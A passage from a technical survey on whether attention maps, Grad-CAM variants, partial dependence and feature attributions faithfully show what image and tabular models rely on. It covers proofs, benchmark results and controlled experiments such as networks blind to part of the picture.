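The class score for "tumour" is 1.1. Patch A is the brightest on the heat map, but its contribution to that score is negative. If we remove the patch and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one, the score rises to 4.25.

Average pooling, which CAM requires, is the special case in which every location has the same weight. Its attention map would be uniform, although the network may depend on some locations far more than others. CAM shows those differences because it includes the classifier's weights. The attention map in this design is also the same for every class, so it cannot show why the network scored "dog" above "cat".

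In many networks, features can also bypass the module. A ResNet block adds its input to its output through a *skip connection*, and CBAM acts only on the output of the block's convolutions. If the input at some location is 3, the convolutions produce 2 and the module's weight is 0, the block still passes on 3. A dark area on a CBAM map may therefore mean only that this block added little there.

Weighted features may also contain information from other parts of the picture. Each cell in a late convolutional layer has a wide receptive field, so a module at that layer, like Grad-CAM, has difficulty tying a cell to one part of the picture. In Jetley and colleagues' version with $\ell_i \cdot g$, the weights also depend on the whole picture. A watermark in a corner that is dark on the attention map could therefore change the prediction by shifting weight from one part of the dog to another.

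Standard attention pooling largely avoids this mixing because the network processes each patch separately before the weighted sum. TransMIL, a later design, mixes information between patches before the sum. In *CAR-MIL*, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) report results for both on lymph node slides where experts had outlined the tumours. TransMIL was slightly better at classifying slides (99.9 against 98.7, where 100 is perfect), but its attention was far worse at picking out tumour patches (28.2 against 93.2). Overlap with tumours does not measure faithfulness, and the way they extracted TransMIL's map may have contributed to the low figure. Still, we would expect a low figure if information about the tumour had already spread to other patches.

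### The dispute in language processing

Researchers first debated these questions about language models, where attention weights are assigned to words. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the words with large weights were not necessarily the ones that mattered most, and that very different weights could give nearly the same prediction. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) argued in reply that the conclusion depends on how one defines explanation, and that a test has to take the rest of the model into account.

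Both sides' arguments apply to image networks, and most directly to attention pooling, which also has one set of weights shortly before the output. Different weights can give the same prediction when the features are alike. Neighbouring cells of a feature map have overlapping receptive fields, so features may be almost identical across a stretch of sky, and moving weight within it barely changes the prediction. The total weight on the sky may still matter, so readers have more reason to trust the map's broad pattern than its details.

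Wiegreffe and Pinter's demand matters as much for images, because the network learns its attention weights and its later layers together. Replacing the attention weights by hand can give those layers inputs unlike any in training, which is extrapolation again. A strange change in the prediction then does not show that the original weights were a poor explanation.

### When the highest weight counts against the prediction

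Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot separate evidence for a prediction from evidence against it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. For each input, they took the word or image region $x^*$ with the largest explanation weight, removed it, and recorded how much the model's confidence in its original answer fell:

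$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat y}$$

A positive weight implies that the region supported the answer, so removing the region should lower the model's confidence and make $\Delta C$ positive. If confidence rises instead, the explanation has the direction of the effect wrong, and Liu and colleagues count a *violation*. They removed features by deleting them, setting their attention weights to zero, or replacing them with a blank, and averaged the results across the three methods because any one of them may produce unnatural inputs.

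The table shows the share of inputs with a violation on two text datasets, Yelp and AGNews, and on VQA 2.0, where models answer written questions about pictures. The gradient here is the rate at which the model's output changes with the attention weight.

| Explanation | Yelp | AGNews | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
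| Weight × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Weight × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

For 40% of the questions about pictures, removing the most heavily weighted region made the model more confident in its answer. Multiplying each weight by its gradient nearly eliminated these cases. In the linear example above, the gradient with respect to a patch's weight is the patch's score, so the product is exactly the patch's contribution.

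Liu and colleagues attribute much of raw attention's failure to its inability to mark a feature as negative. Their results suggest that it also often fails because it ranks the wrong feature first. Multiplying attention by the size of the gradient never gives a negative value either, yet on Yelp this did about as well as using the sign, and on AGNews it did better.

None of these models was an image classifier with an attention module. The text models used either a recurrent network, which reads words in order, or a convolutional one. Of the four models for pictures, one used a grid of features from a convolutional ResNet and the other three used features of detected objects. Two of the four were transformers, which rely on attention throughout. The results show that the fault occurs in practice, but the 40% figure may not hold for CBAM or for tissue slides. Liu and colleagues also found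 more violations in text models with more layers, which is a concern for deep image networks.

### Tests on tissue slides

Pathology offers the most direct evidence on attention weights for images, partly because so many pathology studies display them. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) still lists attention as a method that highlights "decision-driving patches". It advises checking the maps against regions that experts have marked, which measures plausibility. In *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) note that researchers use heat maps to validate pathology models and to look for signs of disease in tissue, although hardly anyone has investigated whether the maps are valid.

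Chraki and colleagues tested attention pooling on sets of handwritten digits, where they knew which digits were evidence for each label. In one task, a set belonged to class 1 if it contained an 8 but no 9, class 2 if it contained a 9 but no 8, class 3 if it contained both, and class 0 if it contained neither. A 9 is evidence against class 1. In the other task, the network had to detect whether a set contained two consecutive digits between 0 and 4. They scored how well the attention weights picked out the supporting digits, and how well they picked out supporting and refuting digits on average, with 100 as a perfect score. They took low attention as a sign of refuting evidence. For comparison, they ran each digit on its own through the model and used the prediction as the digit's importance.

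| Task and evidence | Random weights | Attention | One digit at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8s and 9s, supporting only | 30.6 | 86.8 | 87.9 |
| 8s and 9s, supporting and refuting | 31.2 | 53.1 | 87.7 |
| Consecutive digits, supporting only | 54.2 | 76.9 | 78.5 |
| Consecutive digits, supporting and refuting | 54.2 | 61.5 | 78.5 |

Attention did almost as well as the comparison method at finding supporting evidence. It did much worse when refuting evidence also counted, which is unsurprising, since a digit with a low weight may be irrelevant rather than refuting. The result for 8s and 9s is more convincing, because the network classified those sets almost perfectly (99.1), so it had probably learned the rule. The network scored only 85.7 on consecutive digits, and some of the mismatch there may arise because it had not fully learned the rule.

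Another way to include the refuting evidence is to build the model so that the patches' scores add up to the prediction. *Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning* (2024) describes this *additive* design, in which scores can be negative. In Chraki and colleagues' tests with 8s and 9s, the additive model's patch scores reached 76.8 for supporting and refuting evidence together, compared with 53.4 for the same model's attention weights. However, the scores varied considerably between training runs. A sum of patch scores also cannot represent evidence that depends on a combination of patches, such as a 3 that matters only when there is also a 4.

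Chraki and colleagues removed patches from real breast cancer slides in order of attention weight, starting with the highest. If the weights reflected how much the model relied on each patch, its confidence should have fallen steadily, but with ordinary attention pooling it did not.

Chraki and colleagues ran these tests to promote their own design, which trains two attention modules together. One supports the correct prediction, while the other must stay close to the first but lead to a different prediction, so that the difference between them shows which patches the answer depends on. Confidence fell smoothly when they removed patches in order of that difference. But this test compares a map built from two modules with a single raw attention map. Multiplying the ordinary attention weights by the patches' own scores would have been a stronger baseline, and it requires no retraining.

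*Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* introduces HIPPO, a method that edits slides by changing patches of tissue. Applied to attention-pooling models that look for breast cancer that has spread, HIPPO showed that the attention maps often highlighted regions with no direct influence on the prediction. The models could also miss small tumours and be misled by healthy tissue, faults that a reader would hope to catch with a heat map.

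*DTFD-MIL* (2022) compared heat maps on a few lymph-node slides and found strong highlights in the attention maps even for healthy ones. Most of these highlights were absent from maps of each patch's estimated tumour probability. The rescaling explains at least part of this, because it produces a bright spot in every slide's attention map, as it does in every Grad-CAM map.

Jung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *ReaMIL*, train a model to stay confident in the right answer when given only a few selected patches. On lung cancer slides, about 8 patches on average were enough for a probability of 0.9. This result is more useful than a high attention weight because it concerns the prediction directly. However, the model may still use the other patches when given the whole slide, and the result may not hold for models without this training.

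### Channel weights and what they are for

Researchers have studied CBAM's weights less. In the closest test, *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism* (2021), Ye, He and colleagues used the older Squeeze-and-Excitation module, which weights only channels. CBAM computes its channel weights the same way, apart from the added maximum. Ye and colleagues compared the module's weights on 10,000 test pictures with importance scores from FullGrad, a gradient-based explanation method. For most pictures, the rank correlation was only about 0.05, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

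The cosine similarity, another measure of agreement, was above 0.7, but this means little when all the values are positive. Two long lists of unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. The rank correlation is more informative, though it shows only that the two methods disagree, and FullGrad may be the inaccurate one.

Woo and colleagues conjecture that CBAM improves accuracy because it focuses on the object and suppresses clutter. Ye and colleagues doubt this kind of explanation. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten classes, and got 79.6% right without the module and 80.4% with it. When the module added its weights to the features instead of multiplying by them, accuracy was 79.7%. They conclude that modules help because multiplication makes the network's output vary more smoothly around real pictures. Differences of less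 than one percentage point in small networks are weak evidence for that. But if they are right, a module can improve accuracy without its weights marking what is important, so better accuracy would not be a reason to trust the map.

### Training a network to produce better maps

Since attention maps often fall on the wrong places, some researchers train networks to correct them. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, use "attention" for the Grad-CAM map, and their networks need no attention module. They start from pictures in which someone has outlined the object. During training, they compute the map's average value inside the outline, $\alpha$, and outside it, $\beta$, and minimise

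$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,(\beta - \alpha)$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the map gets. The experiments used six networks, three of them purely convolutional, with breast ultrasound images and pictures of pets and flowers.

The maps changed a lot. For ResNet-18 on pets, the overlap between map and animal, as a share of the area that either covers, rose from 10.8% to 67.2%. Accuracy often improved too, in this case from 73.9% to 78.2%.

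Hundal and colleagues recognise that a map on the object need not be faithful, so they removed pixels in the order of each map's values and, in a separate test, inserted them into a black picture in the same order. They report that faithfulness improved by over 35%, but only relative to networks trained with rougher outlines from another model. Compared with ordinary training, average confidence was 13.6% lower during removal and 6.4% higher during insertion, pooled over all networks and datasets. Aligning the maps with the object therefore improved faithfulness somewhat by this measure, but far less than the change in the maps would suggest.

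It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the network and how much from the map. Removing the animal from a picture would probably lower an ordinary network's confidence too. One could check this by removing pixels from the ordinary network's input images in the order the new maps rank them. Once a network has been trained to place its Grad-CAM map on the animal, finding the map there is weaker evidence that the network has avoided a shortcut.

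TAME (2022), by Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris, instead freezes a trained classifier and trains a separate attention module to turn feature maps from several of its layers into a heat map for each class. T-TAME (2024) extends the method to vision transformers. Despite the word "attention" in their names, both are post-hoc methods like Grad-CAM. The module's weights play no part in the original prediction, so the argument from construction does not apply. The module is trained by masking pictures with its maps and checking whether the frozen classifier still predicts the class, so the objection to Score-CAM's masked pictures applies here too.

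## What can be proved about the two kinds of explanation

A proof about an explanation method applies to every model that meets its conditions, so unlike an experiment, it doesn't depend on whether the tested models were typical. It establishes nothing about other models. Some of the conditions below are narrow, and one excludes every trained network.

### What partial dependence recovers

Suppose a model adds a function of $x_1$ to a function of the other features, so that $f = g(x_1) + h(x_{\text{rest}})$. Then

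$$PD(v) = E\big[g(v) + h(X_{\text{rest}})\big] = g(v) + E\big[h(X_{\text{rest}})\big]$$

The last term does not contain $v$, so the curve is $g$ moved up or down by a constant. If the model multiplies the two functions instead, then

$$PD(v) = E\big[g(v)\,h(X_{\text{rest}})\big] = g(v)\,E\big[h(X_{\text{rest}})\big]$$

and the curve is $g$ times a constant factor. If that factor is zero, the curve is flat and $g$ is lost. Neither calculation requires independent features, because the average of $h$ runs over the same rows whatever $v$ is.

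The marginal plot fails even in the additive case, because with correlated features the average of $h$ near $v$ changes with $v$. ALE recovers an additive $g$, since the slope in every row is $g'(z)$ and the slopes add up to $g(v) - g(z_0)$. In the multiplicative case, ALE before centring is

$$\int_{z_0}^{v} g'(z)\,E\big[h(X_{\text{rest}})\,|\,X_1 = z\big]\,dz$$

which is proportional to $g$ only if the average of $h$ is the same at every value of $x_1$. On the diagonal data from the earlier example, with $f = x_1 x_2$, that average is $z$ itself, and this is why the ALE curve bent towards $v^2/2$.

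The guarantee for partial dependence requires the model to be additive or multiplicative everywhere, including on combinations of features that never occur. It doesn't cover a network that is additive only near its training data, because partial dependence also averages the network's predictions away from that data. Models that add separate terms by design, such as the Airbnb price model, meet the condition.

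### From the model to the world

A partial dependence curve needs no causal assumptions to describe the model's output. Whoever runs the model sets $x_1$ and leaves the other inputs unchanged, so any change in the prediction is an effect of $x_1$ on the prediction. Inferring effects in the world from the curve does require causal assumptions. For example, adding a watermark to a picture of a cat may raise the dog score without changing which animal is in the picture.

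Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, observed that partial dependence has exactly the same formula as the *back-door adjustment* of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causality. The adjustment estimates what would happen to an outcome $Y$ if someone set $x_1$ to $v$, using data in which nobody did so:

$$E\big[Y\,|\,do(X_1 = v)\big] = E_{X_{\text{rest}}}\Big[E\big[Y\,|\,X_1 = v,\, X_{\text{rest}}\big]\Big]$$

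If the model's prediction equals the true average outcome for each kind of case, the right-hand side is $PD(v)$.

The equation holds only if the other features satisfy the *back-door criterion*. The survey *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning* defines it by two conditions on a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. First, none of the other features may be a consequence of $x_1$, so that the model does not hold fixed anything $x_1$ changes. Second, the other features must together block every path between $x_1$ and the outcome that begins with an arrow into $x_1$, so that the model accounts for whatever influences both.

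Both conditions can fail with the bicycle data. The time of year affects both the temperature and how many people are on holiday, so a model without the month would attribute some of the holiday rentals to the temperature. Including the feeling temperature causes the opposite problem, because it is partly a consequence of the ordinary temperature. Suppose the model is $2t + 3w$, where $t$ is the ordinary temperature and $w$ the feeling temperature, and each extra degree of $t$ also raises $w$ by one. The partial dependence on $t$ has a slope of 2, because the procedure holds $w$ fixed, but actually warming an hour by one degree adds 5 rentals. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) develops curves for such causal questions, but the user must supply the causal diagram.

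The watermark fails the criterion, and adding other features could not fix this, because the outcome (whether a picture showed a dog) influenced the feature (whether it got a watermark).

Even when the criterion holds, the data must contain cases of every kind at each value of $x_1$. Otherwise Hooker and Mentch's objection to extrapolation applies in full.

### One model, three curves

Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, give an example in which the data alone decide the direction of the curve. The model's output is 1 if $x_1 x_2$ is positive and 0 otherwise. For a positive $v$, the product is positive whenever $x_2$ is positive, and for a negative $v$ whenever $x_2$ is negative, so

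$$PD(v) = \begin{cases} P(X_2 > 0) & \text{if } v > 0\\ P(X_2 < 0) & \text{if } v < 0\end{cases}$$

If $x_2$ is spread evenly between $a$ and $b$, with zero somewhere between them, these probabilities are $b/(b-a)$ and $-a/(b-a)$. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign, which would make the probability negative.)

| Range of $x_2$ | Partial dependence for $x_1 < 0$ | Partial dependence for $x_1 > 0$ |
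|---|---|---|
| −1 to 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| −3 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every row of the table uses the same model, yet the curve steps up, steps down or stays flat depending on the row. Two hospitals that bought the same program could plot the curve for their own patients and reach opposite conclusions about a feature. Each curve would be a correct average for that hospital's patients, but neither would be a property of the program alone.

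ICE curves would reveal the problem. Every patient's curve has a full-size step, upwards if $x_2$ is positive and downwards if it is negative. The hospitals differ only in how many patients have each kind of curve.

### How far the curve can move

Baniecki and colleagues also prove a limit on such changes. Let $p$ and $q$ be the distributions of the other features in two datasets, and let $B$ be the largest size that a prediction can have, ignoring its sign. Then

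$$\big|PD_p(v) - PD_q(v)\big| \le 2B\; d_{TV}(p, q)$$

Here $d_{TV}$ is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to any event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Both averages use the same model, so their difference is the integral of $f(v, x)\,(p(x) - q(x))$ over $x$. Since $|f| \le B$, the size of this difference is at most $B \int |p(x) - q(x)|\,dx = 2B\,d_{TV}$, which proves the bound.

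In the example above, half of the range from −1 to 3 lies outside the range from −3 to 1, so the distance $d_{TV}$ is 0.5. With $B = 1$, the bound allows a change of 1, and the actual change is 0.5. If the predictions are probabilities, subtracting 0.5 from each one halves the bound, because it shifts both curves equally and reduces $B$ to 0.5. The bound is then $d_{TV}$, which equals the actual change in this example.

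If someone replaces 2% of the rows in a dataset, a partial dependence curve of probabilities can move by at most 0.02 at any point. This bound does not help when every row changes slightly. If none of the new rows matches an old one, the distance between the two sets of rows is 1, so the bound allows the curve to move by up to 1, even though the curve of a smooth model would hardly move.

The marginal plot has a bound of the same form, but it uses the distance between the distributions of the other features among cases with $x_1 = v$. For ALE, Baniecki and colleagues replace $B$ with the model's steepest slope times the distance from the low end of the feature's range. This bound gets looser as the feature's value increases, because ALE adds up local effects and their errors accumulate. It also doesn't apply to decision trees or to the sign example, because their predictions jump. In Baniecki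 and colleagues' experiments with networks trained on tabular data, partial dependence was on average more stable than the marginal plot when the data changed.

A change in the model raises a different problem. Between two models, the partial dependence curves can differ by at most the largest difference between the models' predictions, but that maximum runs over all possible inputs, realistic or not. For the marginal plot, it runs only over inputs that can occur. The rows (0,0), (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3) show how much this matters, because the three models below agree on all of them:

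| Model | Partial dependence at 0, 1, 2, 3 | Marginal plot at 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 x_2$ | 0, 1.5, 3, 4.5 | 0, 1, 4, 9 |
| $x_1^2$ | 0, 1, 4, 9 | 0, 1, 4, 9 |
| $x_2^2$ | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 0, 1, 4, 9 |

Partial dependence gives three different curves for models that agree on cases like these four, which is a drawback for someone who cares only about such cases. But an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses $x_1$ gets the right answer from partial dependence, which is flat for $x_2^2$, and cannot tell from the marginal plot. Sensitivity to the model is a merit when the aim is faithfulness. ALE's bound for a change of model depends on differences in slope rather than in predictions. ALE curves also changed much less than partial dependence curves when Baniecki and colleagues randomised the weights of networks.

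### Where three attention maps agree

Proofs about attention maps depend on the layers after the feature maps. Common designs such as ResNet end in average pooling and one linear layer. In these networks, the gradient of the class score is $w_k^c/Z$ at every cell of feature map $k$, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map apart from scaling and clipping.

The result holds at the last convolutional layer and for the class score. Some people take the gradient of the probability $p_c$ instead, and then it becomes

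$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{p_c}{Z}\Big(w_k^c - \sum_d p_d\, w_k^d\Big)$$

where $d$ runs over all the classes. This is still the same at every cell of a feature map, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree with each other, but no longer with CAM. The bracket subtracts the average weight of all classes. If the network hesitates only between dog and cat, a channel that supports both equally gets a weight of zero. That map answers a different question, namely what favours "dog" over the alternatives.

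### The HiResCAM guarantee

The guarantee that Draelos and Carin proved for HiResCAM covers a somewhat larger group of networks. The convolutional layers must lead into exactly one fully connected linear layer, with or without average pooling in between, and the user must compute the map at the last convolutional layer from the class score. Each cell of each feature map then has its own fixed weight $w^c_{k,ij}$, which is also its gradient, and

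$$S_c = b_c + \sum_{i,j} H_c(i,j), \qquad H_c(i,j) = \sum_k w^c_{k,ij}\,A^k_{ij}$$

where $b_c$ is a constant. The map shows the very terms that the network adds up to reach the score. A positive cell raised the score and a negative cell lowered it.

Draelos and Carin also measured the distance between each map and "the locations the model used", for 20 kinds of object and two networks. The distance was always 0 for HiResCAM and between 0.63 and 3.03 for Grad-CAM. Because of the proof, they used the HiResCAM map itself as the correct answer, so its zeros were guaranteed and are not separate evidence for the theorem. The Grad-CAM distances do show that its maps depart from the calculation in real networks as well as contrived ones.

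The guarantee applies to cells of the last layer, but a reader sees pixels. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) reports that, for a network that could not use the bottom 24% of its pictures, the enlarged HiResCAM map was blank over 61% of the picture area. Much of that blank area could still influence the output through the receptive fields of cells higher up in the map.

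A cell can also be dark even though the network used it, since the contributions of different channels may cancel. A cell where a feature is absent contributes nothing, even if that absence kept the score high.

The guarantee no longer holds if the network has one more dense layer. For example, if a single cell has value $a$, a hidden unit computes $\max(1 - a, 0)$, and the score is 1 minus that unit's output, then the score equals $\min(a, 1)$, the saturated function from earlier. At $a = 4$, HiResCAM wrongly gives zero, just as Grad-CAM does.

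For sensitive uses, Draelos and Carin therefore recommend CAM or HiResCAM on networks with suitable final layers. They add that proof is the only way to know that a method is faithful to a type of model. This standard seems too strict, since it would leave no way to assess most of the heat maps in use.

### Bright areas that cannot affect the output

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a result about Grad-CAM's failure for a network with one convolutional layer of $V$ filters. The network sets negative values to zero, takes the maximum of each small block of cells, and passes the results to one linear layer. They set the linear weights for the lower half of the feature maps to zero, so the lower half of the picture cannot affect the output, apart from a little overlap at the boundary. The filters and the remaining weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard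 deviation $\tau$, as in a network before training.

If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at any cell satisfies

$$E\big[L_c(i,j)\big] \;\ge\; \frac{V - 20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert m \rVert$$

Here $h$ and $w$ are the height and width of the feature maps, $h'$ and $w'$ are their height and width after the maximum step, and $\lVert m \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values in the patch beneath the cell. The right-hand side is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, in the lower half as well as the upper.

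The cause is again that Grad-CAM uses a single weight per channel. It applies that weight to every cell, including those in the invisible lower half, whether or not the cell is connected to the output. On average, a random network's Grad-CAM map is as bright over the lower half as over equally bright patches in the visible upper half.

The theorem shows only that Grad-CAM will often highlight the invisible half of a picture, not that it will do so for a particular picture. In this random network, the weighted sum at a cell is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average is zero. Grad-CAM then sets the negative values to zero, which makes the average positive.

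A network with random weights has also learned nothing, so there is little in it to explain. Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend the assumption by citing work in which some networks stay close to their initial weights during training, and they also found the same fault in a trained network. They describe a single linear layer as the dominant design since ResNet, but in ResNet that layer follows average pooling, so every cell of a feature map shares one weight and no region can be cut off in this way. The theorem applies to networks whose linear layer can give different locations different weights.

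In these examples, the method alone makes the map misleading. People can also deliberately make attention maps and partial dependence plots misleading while barely changing the model's predictions.

### Questions that attributions cannot answer

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a broader negative result. A feature attribution method gives each input feature a number for one prediction. The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if the numbers add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction on some baseline data. It is *linear* if, whenever the model adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's number depends only on that feature's function. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties. SHAP averages the change in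 the prediction when a feature joins various subsets of the others, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one.

The question is how the prediction would change if one feature varied within a given interval around its current value. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would help, and an auditor may want to know whether the output depends on a watermark's pixels.

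A model with one feature shows why the attribution can't settle this. Let the present value be 0, the interval run from −1 to 1, and the baseline be the single value 2. Completeness forces the attribution to be $f(0) - f(2)$. Now consider three models:

- $f(z) = z$ up to 1, then $2 - z$, which rises throughout the interval
- $f(z) = -z$ up to 1, then $z - 2$, which falls throughout the interval
- $f(z) = 0$ everywhere

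All three models output zero at 0 and at 2, so every complete method gives all three an attribution of zero. The attribution alone therefore cannot show whether a model's output rises with the feature, falls with it or does not depend on it. The general proof works the same way. It keeps the model fixed inside the interval and changes it outside to give the attribution any chosen value.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the conclusion in terms of a rule that reads the attribution and decides whether the model has some behaviour, such as rising. The rule's *sensitivity* is its chance of detecting the behaviour in the model where it does worst. Its *specificity* is its chance of correctly denying the behaviour, again for the worst model. They prove that

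$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

and a coin toss already achieves 1. The set of possible models must be rich enough to include functions made of a few straight pieces, which networks of moderate size are, and some baseline data must lie outside the interval. Linear models are exempt, and there the usual methods give the right answer.

Bilodeau and colleagues give some evidence that these rules fail on more than just the worst models. For the simple models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a bell curve and a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution at $x = 1$ disagrees with the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. In their experiments with trained networks, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were also close to guessing in nearly every case. On images, every method they tried was close to guessing, including plain gradients. They treated single pixels as features in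 the image experiments, so this result is only weak evidence against maps of whole regions.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related theorem for much simpler functions, showing that one group of correlated features is enough to make attribution to single features fail. It also gives a positive result for attribution to groups of features, which is encouraging for images because neighbouring pixels are nearly always correlated.

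The theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues do not cover Grad-CAM, because it scores locations in a feature map rather than input features, and because its values, after clipping and rescaling, don't add up to any difference in predictions. Even so, Grad-CAM can fail to show what a network uses. In the four-cell example, two networks had identical Grad-CAM maps although only one used the bottom-right corner, so no rule based on the map could tell them apart. The values of CAM and HiResCAM do add up to the class score, apart from a constant, if the network has the right final layers. The impossibility result does not apply to these two methods because the step they explain, from the last feature maps to the score, is linear.

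The theorems don't cover partial dependence either, because it gives a curve for a whole dataset rather than a number for one case. It does answer the question correctly for the models in the proof, which are sums of single-feature functions, the kind of model it recovers. When features interact, however, it has a similar weakness. If $x_2$ ranges from −1 to 1, the sign example has the same flat curve as a model that always outputs 0.5, so readers can't tell from the curve whether $x_1$ matters for a given case.

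Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient answers the question for small enough changes. For larger ones, they suggest running the model repeatedly with the feature at different values, which amounts to drawing a short piece of an ICE curve. If the output cannot change faster than the input, their formula gives a 92% chance that five random trials will detect an effect of 0.01 within a range of 0.05, with no false alarms. For ten pixels changed together, they estimate that a chance above 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs, and this number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Searching a whole photograph this way is therefore impossible in practice, so someone first has to choose a few changes to test.

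## Experiments in which the right explanation is known

Researchers who build a network, or the data it learns from, can know in advance what the network can use. If they cut every connection from part of the picture, that part can't affect the output. If they train on pictures where only one thing predicts the label, a network that does well on new pictures has almost certainly learned to use that thing. They can then compute an explanation and score it against the known answer. Yang and Kim did this using dogs pasted into pictures, and Goyal and colleagues did it using coloured bars.

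A failure in such an experiment is more informative than a success. If, in even one network, a method highlights a region that cannot affect the output, then its highlights do not guarantee relevance. A success shows only that the method was right about a network designed to be easy to check. A method that finds one large, isolated cue may still be wrong about the many overlapping cues in an ordinary photograph.

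### A network that cannot see the bottom of the picture

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, when a network has random weights, Grad-CAM tends to highlight image regions that cannot affect the network's output. To test whether this also happens after training, they altered VGG16, a network with several dense layers at the end. They removed its last max-pooling step, so that 256 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells feed the first dense layer. They then set every weight connecting the bottom 9 rows of cells to that layer to zero, kept those weights fixed, and trained the rest of the network on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

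The 5 rows of cells that remain connected have wide receptive fields that reach well down the picture, so only the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, 24% of the area, have no path to the output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call this strip the *dead zone*. The masked network's top answer was right for 66.5% of pictures, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the mask. The researchers think the drop in accuracy was small because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the centre.

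For the test they made two sets of 100 pictures, each showing two animals of the same kind, one above the other. In STACK-MIX, the top 170 rows come from one photograph and the bottom 54 rows from another. In STACK-GEN, an image generator drew one animal stacked on another, and the researchers cropped the result so that one animal lay mostly in the dead zone. A faithful map would leave that animal dark. The score is

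$$\mu = 100 \times \frac{\lVert L_{\text{dead}} \rVert_2}{\lVert L \rVert_2}$$

where $L$ is the map after enlargement, $L_{\text{dead}}$ is its bottom 54 rows, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared values.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
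| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Grad-CAM's score of 22.7 means that about 5% of the map's squared values, not 22.7% of its brightness, fell in the part of the picture the network could not use. A map with the same value everywhere would score $100\sqrt{54/224}$, or about 49, which corresponds to 24%. Grad-CAM therefore put most of its emphasis on the part the network could use, but it still highlighted an animal that had no effect on the prediction. Its scores also varied a lot between pictures, with a standard deviation of 13.4 on STACK-MIX.

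Eigen-CAM did no better than a uniform map, as expected, because the mask sits in the dense layers and Eigen-CAM ignores everything after the feature maps. Opti-CAM searches for the channel weights that give the highest class score when the map masks the picture. Brightening the dead zone in the map doesn't change that score, so the search does not penalize it.

HiResCAM's zero was guaranteed because the gradient is zero in the masked rows. These zero gradients also produce the oversized blank area mentioned earlier, which covers much of the image area that can affect the network's output.

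The test pictures are close to a worst case for methods with one weight per channel. Two animals of the same kind activate the same channels, so any weight that brightens the upper animal also brightens the lower one. The scores would probably be lower with plain grass in the dead zone. The experiment shows that the fault persists in a reasonably accurate trained network, but not how often it would mislead someone looking at everyday photographs.

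### Four pictures in a grid

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, disconnected whole pictures instead of a strip. They arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid and computed a map for the class of one of them. The score for photograph $i$ is the share of the map's positive values that falls on it:

$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j}\sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)}$$

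Here $A^+(p)$ is the positive value at pixel $p$ and $x_i$ is the area of photograph $i$. A perfect map scores 1, and a uniform map scores 0.25.

An older test, the Grid Pointing Game, uses the same score but lets the network process the whole grid at once. Every photograph can then affect every class score, so a map that highlights the wrong photograph may be accurate. In one of Rao and colleagues' examples, two different kinds of dog sat in opposite corners, and features of the second dog influenced the class score for the first. A low test score can therefore reflect either a bad map or a network that uses the other photographs.

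To remove this ambiguity, Rao and colleagues passed each photograph separately through the convolutional layers and gave each its own final classifier, so the other three photographs could not influence its score. They put a second photograph of the same class in the opposite corner to test whether a method marks what the network uses or anything that resembles the class. They used VGG11 and ResNet18 and computed 2,000 maps per method for each version of the test.

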